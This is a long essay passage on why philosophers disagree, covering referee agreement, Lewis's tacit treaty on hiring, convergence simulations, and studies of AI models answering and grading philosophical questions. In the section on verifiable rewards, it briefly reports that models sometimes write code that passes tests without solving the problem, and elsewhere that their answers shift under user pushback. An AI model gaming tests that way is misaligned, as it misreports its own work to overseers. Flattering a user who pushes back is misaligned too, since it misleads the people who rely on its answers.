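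Physicists seemed to agree about which papers were good. Zuckerman and Merton's *Patterns of Evaluation in Science* examined 172 papers that two referees had assessed for *The Physical Review* between 1948 and 1956. One referee recommended acceptance and the other rejection in only five cases. At a sociology journal, pairs of judges agreed 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 53.9 per cent expected by chance. The physicists' figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because referees who accept most papers will often agree by chance.

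None of these figures shows that journals favour disagreement, since editors could reject objections and confirmations at the same rate. The case for a bias rests on testimony and on a plausible guess that authors favour narrow objections because they are easier to publish. Such an objection is clearly new, and a referee can assess it without deciding who is right about, say, free will, whereas a paper reporting that someone else's argument works offers a referee nothing new. One commenter at Daily Nous said that a trained philosopher can always find something objectionable in a manuscript. Nobody seems to have published the figures that would show whether there is a bias, such as the acceptance rates of papers that support an earlier result and papers that dispute it, or the proportion of citations that endorse the work they cite.

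High rejection rates may also make published results less trustworthy. In Daily Nous' *The "Insanely Low Acceptance Rates" of Philosophy Journals*, Schliesser argues that these rates have turned publication into something like a lottery. If he is right, publication in a good journal is only weak evidence that a paper is reliable.

### Hiring and teaching

David Lewis asked in *Academic appointments* (1989) why philosophy departments ignore whether job candidates' views are true. Universities exist to advance knowledge, and a teacher with false views will pass some of them on. One would expect materialists, who think that everything is physical, to vote for materialists, and dualists to vote for dualists. Lewis had taken part in appointments at two departments and seen hundreds of letters of reference. He reported that people praised a candidate's rigour or complained that a talk was shallow,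 but never said that someone should get the job because she was right.

Some reasons for ignoring whether candidates' views are true are acceptable to both sides. The voters might be mistaken, and a department's second dualist might discover something that its seventh materialist would not. Lewis thought that such reasons sometimes outweigh the advantage of being right, but not reliably enough to justify ignoring truth altogether. He concluded that philosophers keep to a "tacit treaty". Materialists would most like nearly everyone to accept materialism and would least like nearly everyone to accept dualism, while dualists have the opposite preferences, and both rank the present mixture in between. If both sides ignore the truth of candidates' views, the mixture becomes more likely and both extremes less likely.

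A treaty that preserves a mixture of the two views can suit both sides if neither is too confident of winning. Suppose, for illustration, that each side values its own triumph at 1, its opponents' triumph at 0 and the mixture at 0.6, and that one side would eventually triumph without a treaty. A materialist who gives her side an even chance expects 0.5 without the treaty and 0.6 with it, and a dualist who gives his side an even chance expects the same. A side that put its chances at 70 per cent would expect 0.7 without the treaty, so it would do better to refuse.

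Lewis accepted that the treaty "prolongs stalemate", but thought this might be worth accepting to stop error from driving out truth. His evidence is one person's experience, and there are other possible explanations. Keren mentions that Michael Hannon and James Nguyen explain hiring practices by the idea that philosophy aims at understanding. A department with that aim could reasonably care more about how well candidates understand a problem than whether their answers are correct. Lewis also exempted mathematicians from his account, because they already agree about what is true and how to tell. So even if he was right about the treaty, it can only preserve a disagreement that began for some other reason.

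Influential teachers can also help to create a consensus. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers observes that the distinction between truths that depend only on meaning and truths that depend on facts was unpopular for decades after Quine attacked it in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism". He thinks Quine's power in the profession and influence on graduate students contributed to this. The consensus did not last, and by 2009 most philosophers accepted the distinction.

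### Specialists who do not take each other's word

Philosophers divide their work much as scientists do. A philosopher who thinks the right act is the one with the best results has to say which results matter. If she says well-being, she then has to explain what it consists of, whether something can add to it without being enjoyed, and how to compare one person's with another's. Each of these questions has its own specialists and literature.

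In his paper on whether philosophers are absurd, Ross of the LSE finds this arrangement puzzling. It would make sense if specialists accepted one another's answers and combined them to answer the original question, but philosophers are notoriously unwilling to do this. Most people would take a chemist's word for the atomic number of gold, but few philosophers would decide whether it is right to steal from the rich to feed the poor by asking a colleague who works on ethics.

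Philosophers can learn from one another without this kind of trust. Readers accepted Gettier's cases because they could see for themselves that the person in the story does not know. But nobody has time to think through more than a small part of the literature like this. Suppose that the answer to a big question depends on eight narrower results. A community of 100 people who trust their specialists might need only eight careful checks, one for each result. If everyone insists on checking everything, they need 800. Even if 80 per cent of them accept each result, only about 17 per cent will accept all eight, assuming that their verdicts on different results are independent. In practice the figure should be higher, because people who accept one result will often accept related ones, but a community can still largely agree about the parts of an answer without agreeing about the whole.

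Philosophers' reluctance to defer to one another is often reasonable, because a second colleague might well give a different answer to a big question. Their disagreement gives them a reason not to trust one another's conclusions, which makes it harder to build up agreement.

Ross argues that trust is both common and sensible among people who share a framework. A specialist in voting theory can rely on a colleague's proof if both accept the same axioms. This makes the division of labour useful within a group, but it doesn't resolve disagreement between groups. Ross concedes that when groups contradict one another most of them must be wrong, so any given philosopher is probably working on a mistaken programme. He takes consolation in the possibility that the work may still help later philosophers to get things right.

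The conventions of philosophical conversation also discourage philosophers from changing their minds. If two friends get different totals for a restaurant bill, each will suspect a mistake in their own sum. But Beebee (2025), in *Oiling the Wheels of the Philosophy Machine*, points out that a philosopher with a theory of causation is not expected to reconsider it merely because an equally able colleague says it is false. The colleague has to produce an objection. Beebee thinks this stubbornness is useful, because philosophers are paid to produce a public stock of well-developed theories, and a theory develops best if someone keeps defending it.

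On Beebee's view, philosophers need not believe what they assert. They only have to take on the job of defending it, and they can do so sincerely even if their motive is that the topic is fashionable and will get them into big journals. If she is right, the number of philosophers defending a position in print would be a poor guide to how many believe it, and surveys should be a better one.

### Why scientists converge anyway

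Chalmers's objection to purely sociological explanations applies here, because scientists also compete for prestige and want credit for being first. They have done so since the first scientific journals appeared. Zuckerman and Merton describe how, in the 1660s, the chemist Robert Boyle worried constantly about "philosophicall robbery", the theft of unpublished work. The Royal Society persuaded researchers like him to share their discoveries by recording the date it first heard of each one, which secured their claim to it. Rivalry helped create the open system of publication that later scientists used to test one another's results.

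There may still be differences of degree. Chalmers mentions that philosophers might get higher rewards for disagreement, tolerate dissent better, or have training that makes them slower to accept a view. He suggests that such factors could matter more if philosophical claims are further from the data, because people with social or professional reasons to resist a claim could then do so more easily.

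An invented example shows how the two causes could combine. Two fields each have 100 published claims, half of them correct. In both fields critics can earn a publication by objecting, so every claim attracts an objection. Referees in the first field have a good external check, and approve 90 per cent of the objections to wrong claims but only 5 per cent of the objections to correct ones. On average, 45 wrong claims and 2.5 correct ones end up with a published objection, so a claim with a published objection has about a 95 per cent chance of being wrong. Referees in the second field have no such check, and approve 70 per cent of the objections to wrong claims and 60 per cent of the objections to correct ones. On average, 35 wrong claims and 30 correct ones end up with a published objection, so the chance is only about 54 per cent.

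Critics have the same incentives in philosophy as in a field with stronger checks, but only in the latter can readers use their objections to decide which claims to drop. Paying philosophers to confirm results would not solve this problem, because without a check, referees would find it just as hard to tell good confirmations from bad ones. Weak checks therefore seem to be a more basic cause than incentives. Descartes's complaint about endless disputes and physicists' disagreement over quantum mechanics also suggest this.

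Incentives could still matter where the evidence is weak but still informative. In the second field, a claim that survives without a published objection has a 57 per cent chance of being correct. Many independent pieces of evidence this weak would together give good reason to believe a claim if they all supported it, but a profession that rewards new objections gives people little reason to collect them.

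### The case for keeping disagreement alive

All this assumes that philosophers ought to converge. Helton (2024), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, calls this assumption the pro-convergence thesis and argues against it. She imagines two communities of thousands of philosophers, each with a tradition lasting centuries or more. In the first, nearly everyone agrees on the core questions and argues only about details. They might all think that morality is a matter of maximising pleasure, for example, but dispute which version of that view is best. In the second, philosophers defend every possible position, and each generation overturns what the last one took for granted. Helton thinks something is obviously wrong with the first community, while the second might be ideal.

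Helton considers several ways of explaining this reaction away. People might prefer what they are used to, but many philosophers find their field's disagreements embarrassing and want the field to change. Readers might imagine that someone is forcing the first community's members to conform, but Helton's reaction stays the same when she stipulates that nobody is. Perhaps the first community really is ideal and people cannot picture how it came to agree by good reasoning. She argues that this would likely be because no amount of skill with today's philosophical methods could produce such agreement, so these methods are entirely wrong for the task. She finds that conclusion so unappealing that she would rather give up the pro-convergence thesis, at least for some areas of philosophy.

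Helton's example supports her conclusion less than it seems to, because the first community agrees throughout the long period she describes, which does suggest dogma. Defenders of convergence have in mind a community that starts out divided and comes to agree because of what its members find out, which seems much less suspicious. The alternative Helton rejects is also not absurd. People who blame the lack of external checks already think that present methods cannot settle many of the big questions, and the fact that philosophers would be sorry if this were true is not an argument against it.

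A more modest case for disagreement, which Helton distinguishes from her own view, is that it helps a community reach the truth in the end. Lewis illustrated this idea with a squad of detectives. If they all pursue the leading suspect, they will duplicate one another's work, and nobody will be on the right trail if that suspect is innocent.

In papers including "The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity" (2010), the philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer simulations to study how a community can agree too soon. In a simple version of his model, scientists choose between an old method that they know works half the time and a new one that is slightly better or slightly worse. Each scientist uses whichever method currently seems better, then updates her opinion by the rules of probability, based on her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from. Anyone who goes back to the old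 method stops producing evidence about the new one.

Suppose that the new method succeeds either 55 or 45 per cent of the time, and that the truth is 55. Three scientists each start with a probability of 0.6 that it is the better method, and each tries it ten times. By bad luck they get three, three and seven successes, 13 in all. If they pool their results, each scientist's probability falls to about 0.40, they all return to the old method, and nobody ever finds the mistake. The chance of 13 or fewer successes in 30 trials is about 14 per cent, so such bad luck would not be very rare. If they do not pool their results at once, the scientist with seven successes raises her probability to about 0.77 and keeps using the new method, and her later results may eventually persuade the others.

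In Zollman's simulations, communities of scientists settled on the better of two methods more often, but more slowly, when each scientist heard from only a few others than when everyone heard from everyone. He compared this to the history of research on stomach ulcers. Most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers after a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, and Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it about three decades later. Later simulations by Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017) showed that limited communication helps only under fairly narrow conditions, chiefly when the two methods are hard to tell apart and there are few scientists or little data.

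In Zollman's model, disagreement is useful only as a stage on the way to agreement. A scientist who persists in disagreeing is useful because further trials will show whether she is right. A philosopher who keeps defending dualism gets no comparable stream of results, so her persistence may keep a true or false view alive without helping her colleagues find out which it is. Zollman's work therefore gives no reason to expect philosophers' present disagreements to lead to agreement, although it does give them a reason not to rush into it.

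### Testing the hypothesis

Comparing areas of philosophy with different rewards is an obvious way to test whether incentives explain the disagreement, but the results would be hard to interpret. Experimental philosophers, for example, publish attempts to repeat one another's studies. A large team led by Florian Cova repeated 40 studies and got the original result about 70 per cent of the time. If experimental philosophers turned out to agree more than metaphysicians, the reason might be their habit of confirming results, or it might be that they have data to check.

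A better test would keep the question fixed and vary the rewards. Researchers could survey philosophers with similar training in countries where promotion depends more or less heavily on publication, or follow the same philosophers before and after they get permanent jobs. If incentives keep philosophers from agreeing, those with less need to publish should change their minds more readily, and their views should converge more. As an experiment, editors could also invite short papers that confirm earlier arguments, then ask readers whether their opinions had shifted.

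If such studies found that philosophers under less pressure agreed more in print but were just as divided in surveys, the rewards would be distorting the literature without causing the underlying disagreement.

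## What AI models say when asked philosophers' survey questions

AI models do not compete for jobs or journal space, and researchers have now given them many of the survey questions that divide philosophers. Some researchers ask a model for its own answer, for instance on whether the mind is physical. Others describe a real philosopher and ask the model to answer as that person would. These tasks need separate treatment because a model that always favours physicalism in its own answers might still simulate a dualist well.

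### Models answering for themselves

David Freeborn, a professor at Northeastern University's London campus, gave the 2020 PhilPapers survey to a range of frontier models. The university's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that most of them often agreed with one another, even where philosophers tend to disagree. This surprised Freeborn because companies market models such as Claude and Grok as ideologically different. The models also preferred vegetarianism or veganism to eating meat. Their answers tended to match those of Bayesian rationalists, who stress reasoning with probabilities, and effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

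A blog post, *The AIs seem like EAs*, found a similar leaning when it asked ten model set-ups open-ended questions about where they would give some money away. Five justified their choice by effective altruist principles, though only two of those five used the term. Two more drew on frameworks or organisations associated with the movement. The other three showed no explicit influence but still ranked effective global health charities first or second.

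The investor Tunguz describes a test in which *The Economist* gave 25 models the World Values Survey, a questionnaire about moral beliefs that people in about 100 countries have answered. Most of the models' answers put more weight on self-expression than on collective basic needs, but the answers differed widely between models.

Freeborn is cautious about calling these answers beliefs. He thinks they may come from the training data or from system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its model. Models also often play a persona, and their answers may shift when a user pushes back. But he thinks the surveys show which views people will usually encounter when they talk to these models.

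The models may also have learned the survey results from their training text, since the results are on a public website, Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. A model that picks the most popular view may therefore be repeating a published result.

### Simulating 277 philosophers

In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) tested how well models can stand in for particular people. They collected the public profiles of 277 philosophers and 5,281 of their answers to the 2020 survey's 100 questions. In each prompt, they gave a model one philosopher's university, doctorate, specialities and interests, and asked it to answer a survey question as that person. They used seven models, one of which was a copy of another with extra training.

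They scored each answer from 0 for "reject" to 1 for "accept", in steps of 0.25, and calculated the variance of the answers to each question. They also measured how strongly philosophers' views correlated with their backgrounds, such as their speciality.

| Source of the answers | Average variance per question | Strongest correlation between background and a view |
|---|---|---|
| The philosophers themselves | 0.062 | 0.57 |
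| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with extra training | 0.028 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 0.93 |

The square root of the variance, a typical distance from the average answer, is about 0.25 for the real philosophers, or one full step on the scale, and about 0.16 for the answers GPT-5.1 gave on their behalf. On ten questions, Claude gave the same answer for every philosopher it simulated.

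The models also exaggerated what specialists believe. In GPT-5.1's simulations, specializing in the philosophy of biology had a correlation of 0.93 with holding the biological view of personal identity, on which a person survives for as long as the living organism does. The 2020 survey found no significant link between the two, and the model may just have associated "biology" with "biological". Specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason in the survey, but the difference averaged 69 points in the simulations.

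This exaggeration seems to be concentrated in particular stereotypes. Across roughly 9,000 pairings of a background feature with a view, the average correlation was slightly weaker in the models (0.077 to 0.091) than among the philosophers (0.099). But the human figure is hard to interpret because each question had only about 53 human answers. With so few answers, chance alone would produce correlations of about that size.

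### How two disputes can merge into one

A simulation can match how philosophers' answers split on each question and still overstate the correlations between their answers to different questions. Suppose 200 real philosophers split evenly on whether the mind is physical, and also on whether there is a god. The table gives invented numbers for this group and a simulation of it.

| Combination of views | Real philosophers | Simulation |
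|---|---|---|
| Physicalist and atheist | 75 | 95 |
| Physicalist and theist | 25 | 5 |
| Non-physicalist and atheist | 25 | 5 |
| Non-physicalist and theist | 75 | 95 |

Each view has 100 supporters in both columns, so anyone who checked one question at a time would find nothing wrong. But the correlation between physicalism and atheism is (75 × 75 − 25 × 25)/100², or 0.5, among the real philosophers and 0.9 in the simulation. The first figure is close to the actual one in the 2020 survey. A guess that a physicalist is also an atheist would be right 75 per cent of the time for the real philosophers and 95 per cent of the time for the simulated ones. Only ten simulated philosophers combine the views in a less usual way, compared with 50 real ones, so the simulated philosophers divide in almost the same way on both questions.

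Shi and Haupt looked for this effect across the whole survey with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of answers that best summarise how people differ. Six such combinations accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in the real philosophers' answers and 28 to 34 per cent in the simulated ones. The links between answers to different questions in the simulations barely resembled the human ones, so the models were not just strengthening the real pattern.

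Some of the lost variety comes from the procedure. Shi and Haupt set the models to always give their most probable answer, to keep chance out of the results. If 60 of every 100 philosophers with a certain profile are physicalists, a model that had learned this perfectly would still answer "physicalism" for all 100. Similarly, a 78 per cent share of theists among philosophers of religion would become 100 per cent. A fairer test would ask for probabilities, or let the model vary its answers in proportion to them. The procedure explains the mistake about philosophers of biology less well, since the survey results showed no clear difference to exaggerate.

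Shi and Haupt gave a copy of Llama extra training on 3,434 examples drawn from 226 philosophers' answers, with mixed results. The overall strength of the links between its answers came closer to the human pattern, but on 15 questions it now gave the same answer for every philosopher.

### Simulated views about scientific realism

In an earlier study, *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) judged simulation more favourably, mainly because they emphasised averages. The study examined views on scientific realism, which holds that successful science describes the world as it really is, including things too small to see. Opponents of realism include instrumentalists, who regard theories as tools for prediction. In a survey by Henne and colleagues, 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science had rated their agreement with 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from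 0 (total disagreement) to 100 (total agreement).

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera asked GPT-3.5-turbo to play each of these 535 people. The prompt for a physicist gave her field, her years of research, and whether her work was theoretical or experimental, and basic or applied. The prompt for a philosopher gave the position she had chosen in the debate, which made the task much easier. The average human rating of a statement differed from the average simulated rating by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera concluded that simulated people could supplement human participants in surveys.

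The spread of the ratings does not support such confidence. The standard deviation was larger for human ratings than for simulated ones, by an average of 14.7 points for physicists and 12.2 for philosophers. Human ratings tended to cover the whole scale or cluster at one end, while simulated ratings clustered around an average. If half of a group rates a statement 10 and the other half rates it 90, a simulation in which everyone answers 50 would match the group's average but show none of its disagreement.

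The simulated people were also somewhat less realist than the humans. They were more coherent, by 7.7 points for physicists and 5.0 for philosophers on a scale that runs to 50. This difference in coherence is also less impressive than it sounds, because the scale measures how little someone's ratings vary once agreement with instrumentalism is counted as disagreement with realism. Someone who rated every statement 50 would get a perfect score without taking a side.

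Discussion between simulated people can produce artificial consensus too. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated 100 human groups that had discussed the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each AI agent started from the answer one participant had given before the discussion. The AI groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups, by about 34 percentage points with ordinary chat models and 44 with models in reasoning mode. The gap was just as large when Shao compared groups with similar participation, so it probably wasn't caused by the roughly one fifth of humans who never posted anything. Because the puzzle has a correct answer, Shao could also check accuracy, and agreement in the AI groups did not track it.

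### What agreement among models would show

Suppose ten models, speaking for themselves, all accept compatibilism about free will. If each independently had a 60 per cent chance of being right, their agreement would be strong evidence for compatibilism. Each answer would multiply the odds in its favour by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Someone who started at even odds would end at 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1, a probability of 98 per cent. If all ten had copied their answer from one source that is right 60 per cent of the time, the probability would be only 60 per cent.

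Most real cases fall between these extremes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents a model's tendency to err as a mixture of a factor common to all models and noise of its own:

Z = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ.

Here U is the common factor, ξ is the model's own noise, each has a variance of 1, and ρ is the correlation between any two models. Averaging k models shrinks the noise but leaves the common factor untouched, so the average has a variance of ρ + (1 − ρ)/k. The average of n independent models would have a variance of 1/n. Setting the two equal shows how many independent models the k correlated ones are worth:

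n = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.9, ten models are worth only 1.1 independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because n can never exceed 1/ρ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli scored their answers against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent voters, and adding more similar models could not raise this above about 2.6. Majority voting was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model and about 94 per cent predicted for nine independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, which would be almost impossible if their errors were independent.

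People's errors overlap as well, but apparently less. Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. This comparison favours people somewhat, because a human majority determined which answers counted as correct. Philosophers are not independent of one another either, since they share textbooks and teachers.

Nobody can calculate such a figure for the models' philosophical answers, because there is no answer key to show which are errors. It could be higher or lower than on Kohli's task. Without a key, disagreement is also one of the few signs of error. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that disagreement exposes the failure when models give different wrong answers, but a wrong answer they share goes unnoticed.

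### Why models make the same mistakes

Different companies train their models on much of the same public text, including encyclopaedia articles and philosophical arguments, which would help explain why changing the company makes so little difference. In Kohli's test, models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than others, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found two models with no publicly stated connection that gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong. They also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, so progress in AI will not necessarily make models' opinions more independent.

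When models share the same errors, their majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, among 15 models answering multiple-choice legal questions, those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. The majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent, and at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. A minority of models could likewise be right about a philosophical question, and counting votes would hide it.

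Similar fine-tuning may narrow the answers further. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) observes that developers train models to be more accurate, less toxic and more responsive to the user's request, all of which may reduce the range of likely outputs. If graders at several companies like the same careful, moderate answers, those companies' models will tend to give similar ones.

Some claims about this uniformity go too far. Other researchers had argued that models form an "Artificial Hivemind" because different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this work compared the answers with responses to unrelated prompts, which will always be less alike than answers to the same question. They still found some extra similarity with a fairer comparison, but they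 could also increase variety by changing the prompt.

Models may also imitate the answer they predict most people would give. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) asked models whether they agreed with various statements and whether most people would. The models gave the same answer to both questions about 90 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence of imitation, because most people are usually right about common sense. If 60 per cent of philosophers held a view, a model that imitated the majority would give that view every time, and several such models would be unanimous.

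Agreement among the models would be stronger evidence if they had learned from different sources. Developers could train several models on separate collections of text, none containing the survey results, and see whether the models still agreed. Kohli calculates that lowering the correlation from 0.39 to 0.20 would make nine models worth 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2.

### Wording, balance and new versions

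Small changes in a question can reverse a model's answer. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared support for a judgment based on probabilities and an egalitarian one in scenarios about different professions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supported the probabilistic judgment in 61 per cent of trials about a firefighter, 1 per cent of those about a construction worker and none of those about a butcher. Human support stayed between 36 and 42 per cent. Philosophers' judgments also shift with the order and wording of cases. If a survey of AI models uses only one wording per question, the answers could reflect that wording rather than a stable view.

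Repeating the same question cannot remove this kind of error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Averaging a model's repeated answers cancelled out their random differences but left its bias on each question. The models also shared much of this bias. In one comparison, averaging the answers of all 15 models did not reduce it, whereas independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of 3.9.

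Models also tend to avoid taking sides. In the simulation by Shi and Haupt, 54 per cent of Mistral's answers were "agnostic", and most of Llama's unusable answers were hedges such as "a combination of views", which was not among the options. Researchers can push a model to choose, but the choice may reveal little about what it would otherwise have said. Leaving out the hedged answers hides a similarity between models that both decline to choose.

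Results also go out of date quickly. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera chose an old model, GPT-3.5-turbo, because it came out before the human survey and so could not have been trained on the results. Newer models have since replaced it, and they may answer differently. A developer can also change a model's philosophical answers by changing its fine-tuning, so successive versions could move towards one view without any new argument for it.

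## Training AI systems in philosophy without an answer key

Developers can change a model's philosophical opinions fairly easily, but making it better at philosophy is much harder, because no automatic check can score its answers to the big questions.

### Why automatic checks work so well

Suppose a model writes eight attempts at adding up the first 100 odd numbers. A program compares each final answer with the known result, 10,000, and scores the attempt 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. If two attempts are right, the average score is 0.25. In one common method, the training program subtracts this average from each score, so each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. It then adjusts the model to make the steps in the right attempts more likely and the steps in the wrong ones less likely. Developers can repeat this with vast numbers of problems without anyone having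 to read the attempts.

These verifiable rewards are imperfect. A model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning and still get full reward, and models sometimes write code that passes the tests without solving the problem. But developers can often expose such failures with new problems and tests, and they can check proofs with Lean.

Progress has sped up most clearly where such checks exist. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that showed a speed-up were concentrated in programming and mathematics, and progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above an earlier model "on verifiable tasks". AI companies have also put more effort into these areas, which may explain part of the speed-up.

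### Grading arguments instead of conclusions

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) proposes a way to score philosophical work without knowing the right answers. It focuses on conceptual questions, which have no accessible ground truth and no agreed method, but on which arguments can still make progress. Whether people have free will is one example. The Riemann hypothesis was also unresolved when the paper was written, but it was not a conceptual question because mathematicians agreed on what would settle it.

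Their idea is that people who disagree about a theory can often agree about how good a particular objection to it is. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism and Bob has two objections. One is that our moral attitudes seem to depend on more than consequences, as the trolley problem suggests. The other is that utilitarianism runs into trouble if the universe contains infinite well-being, since adding to an infinite total does not make it larger. The first is more central to the theory, while the second is harder to dispute. If Alice says she is only concerned with finite cases, the second becomes nearly irrelevant. Alice and Bob could agree on all this without agreeing about utilitarianism.

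The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 texts, which Cooper and colleagues call positions. The topics include AI safety, decision theory, ethics, the philosophy of mind and politics. Many positions come from books, blogs and student essays, and AI models wrote 478 of the critiques. Six people supplied 1,458 ratings, 946 of them by Emery Cooper. They scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, of which four matter most:

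- Centrality: how much damage it would do to the position if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength: how far the critique refutes those claims.
- Correctness: how much of what the critique says is true.
- Clarity: how well a careful reader can pin down what it means.

The raters also recorded how much of the critique was padding and whether it kept to a single issue, and gave it an overall score.

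A critique's centrality and strength can be multiplied to estimate how much of a position it refutes. Suppose a position says that X and Y each have an independent 50 per cent chance of being true, and that Z follows from either. Z then has a probability of 0.75. Refuting X would lower this to 0.5, a fall of one third, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about 0.33. If its reasons against X are good but incomplete, with a strength of 0.6, the product of centrality and strength is 0.2, so the critique refutes about a fifth of the position.

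A critique that only appeals to authority, such as telling a dualist that most philosophers reject dualism, gets a strength of 0, so a model cannot score well by repeating survey results.

### A mistake about Aunt Dahlia

One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers think is impossible:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
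2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry her.

The first critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it overall scores of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05. Premise 1 only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who thinks Bertie has no duty to marry anyone can accept it.

Another critique attacks premise 2. The argument works only if this premise implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do, which is a moral claim. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00.

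Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 and called it excellent. It wrote that premise 1 describes a belief, but then objected that the premise contains a hidden moral claim. That is a common objection to arguments of this kind, so the model may have matched the critique to it without checking whether it applied. Cooper and colleagues consider the failure fairly typical, in that the model reached a wrong conclusion without much thought. They could avoid some such failures by prompting models with worked examples.

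The low scores for the first critique are more secure than the high scores for the second. A philosopher could rate the second critique lower because she holds that premise 2 is a factual claim about a person's reliability, even if some of that person's beliefs are about morality. So even a unanimous verdict on an argument can involve taking a side on a disputed philosophical question.

### How close the models came to the experts

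Cooper and colleagues measured the models' errors in two ways. The first, which we can call the ranking loss, compares pairs of critiques of the same position. A model's loss is 0 if it puts a pair in the same order as Cooper did, the difference between her two overall scores if it reverses the order, and half that difference if it rates the two critiques equally. Preferring the first Aunt Dahlia critique to the second would give a loss of 1.00, while reversing two critiques that she scored 0.45 and 0.43 would give a loss of only 0.02.

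The second measure, the combined loss, is a weighted sum of the errors in the scores themselves. The overall score has a weight of 0.5, the product of centrality and strength 0.2, and correctness and clarity 0.1 each. The two minor scores share the remaining 0.1. On the first Aunt Dahlia critique, Claude Opus 4's scores were higher than Cooper's by 0.9 overall, 0.9 on the product and 1.0 on correctness. Its loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10, or 0.73, about three times its average. The table gives averages for some of the models, where lower is better.

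| Model | Ranking loss | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.222 |
| o3 | 0.094 | 0.236 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.242 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 | 0.319 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 0.365 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 | Not given |

Random ratings should get half of the comparisons wrong, so a model that got every one wrong would lose twice as much, about 0.35. On that scale, GPT-5's error rate was about 23 per cent, with large differences counting more than small ones.

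The experts agreed with one another more than the models agreed with them. On the 209 critiques that both Oesterheld and Cooper rated, Oesterheld's combined loss against Cooper's first ratings was 0.139, while GPT-5's was 0.208. Two other raters had losses of 0.159 and 0.151 on the critiques they shared with Cooper, compared with 0.204 and 0.211 for GPT-5. Cooper and colleagues concluded that the best models were beginning to approach expert performance. Some of the remaining gap may exist because the raters worked on the same project and understood its rubric in the same way.

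The models may also have relied on the critiques' style. AI models wrote a disproportionate share of the weak critiques, and long critiques by experts were almost always strong, so a model could do fairly well by guessing whether an expert or an AI wrote each one. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a smaller model, Qwen 3.6-27B, that learned from the dataset to reject weak AI-written critiques. Its improvement carried over to rewritten critiques, which is some evidence that it had learned more than style.

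Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers, made little difference. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's ranking loss from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, both within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues guess that models learn this kind of reasoning mainly from mathematics and coding, and that it does not transfer well to conceptual questions. However, the models also wrote out some reasoning in ordinary mode, so the comparison tests only the effect of additional reasoning. GPT-5 and o3, which came near the top, are reasoning models, so this kind of training may have helped in ways that the comparison misses.

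### What the experts could not settle

Cooper and colleagues tested how far discussion could bring the raters together. Four people rated 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. The raters then met for seven or eight hours of discussion, with instructions not to change a score merely because others disagreed. Their scores differed from the final average by 0.08 to 0.13 on the combined loss before the discussion, and by 0.06 to 0.07 afterwards. GPT-5's scores differed from the final average by 0.17.

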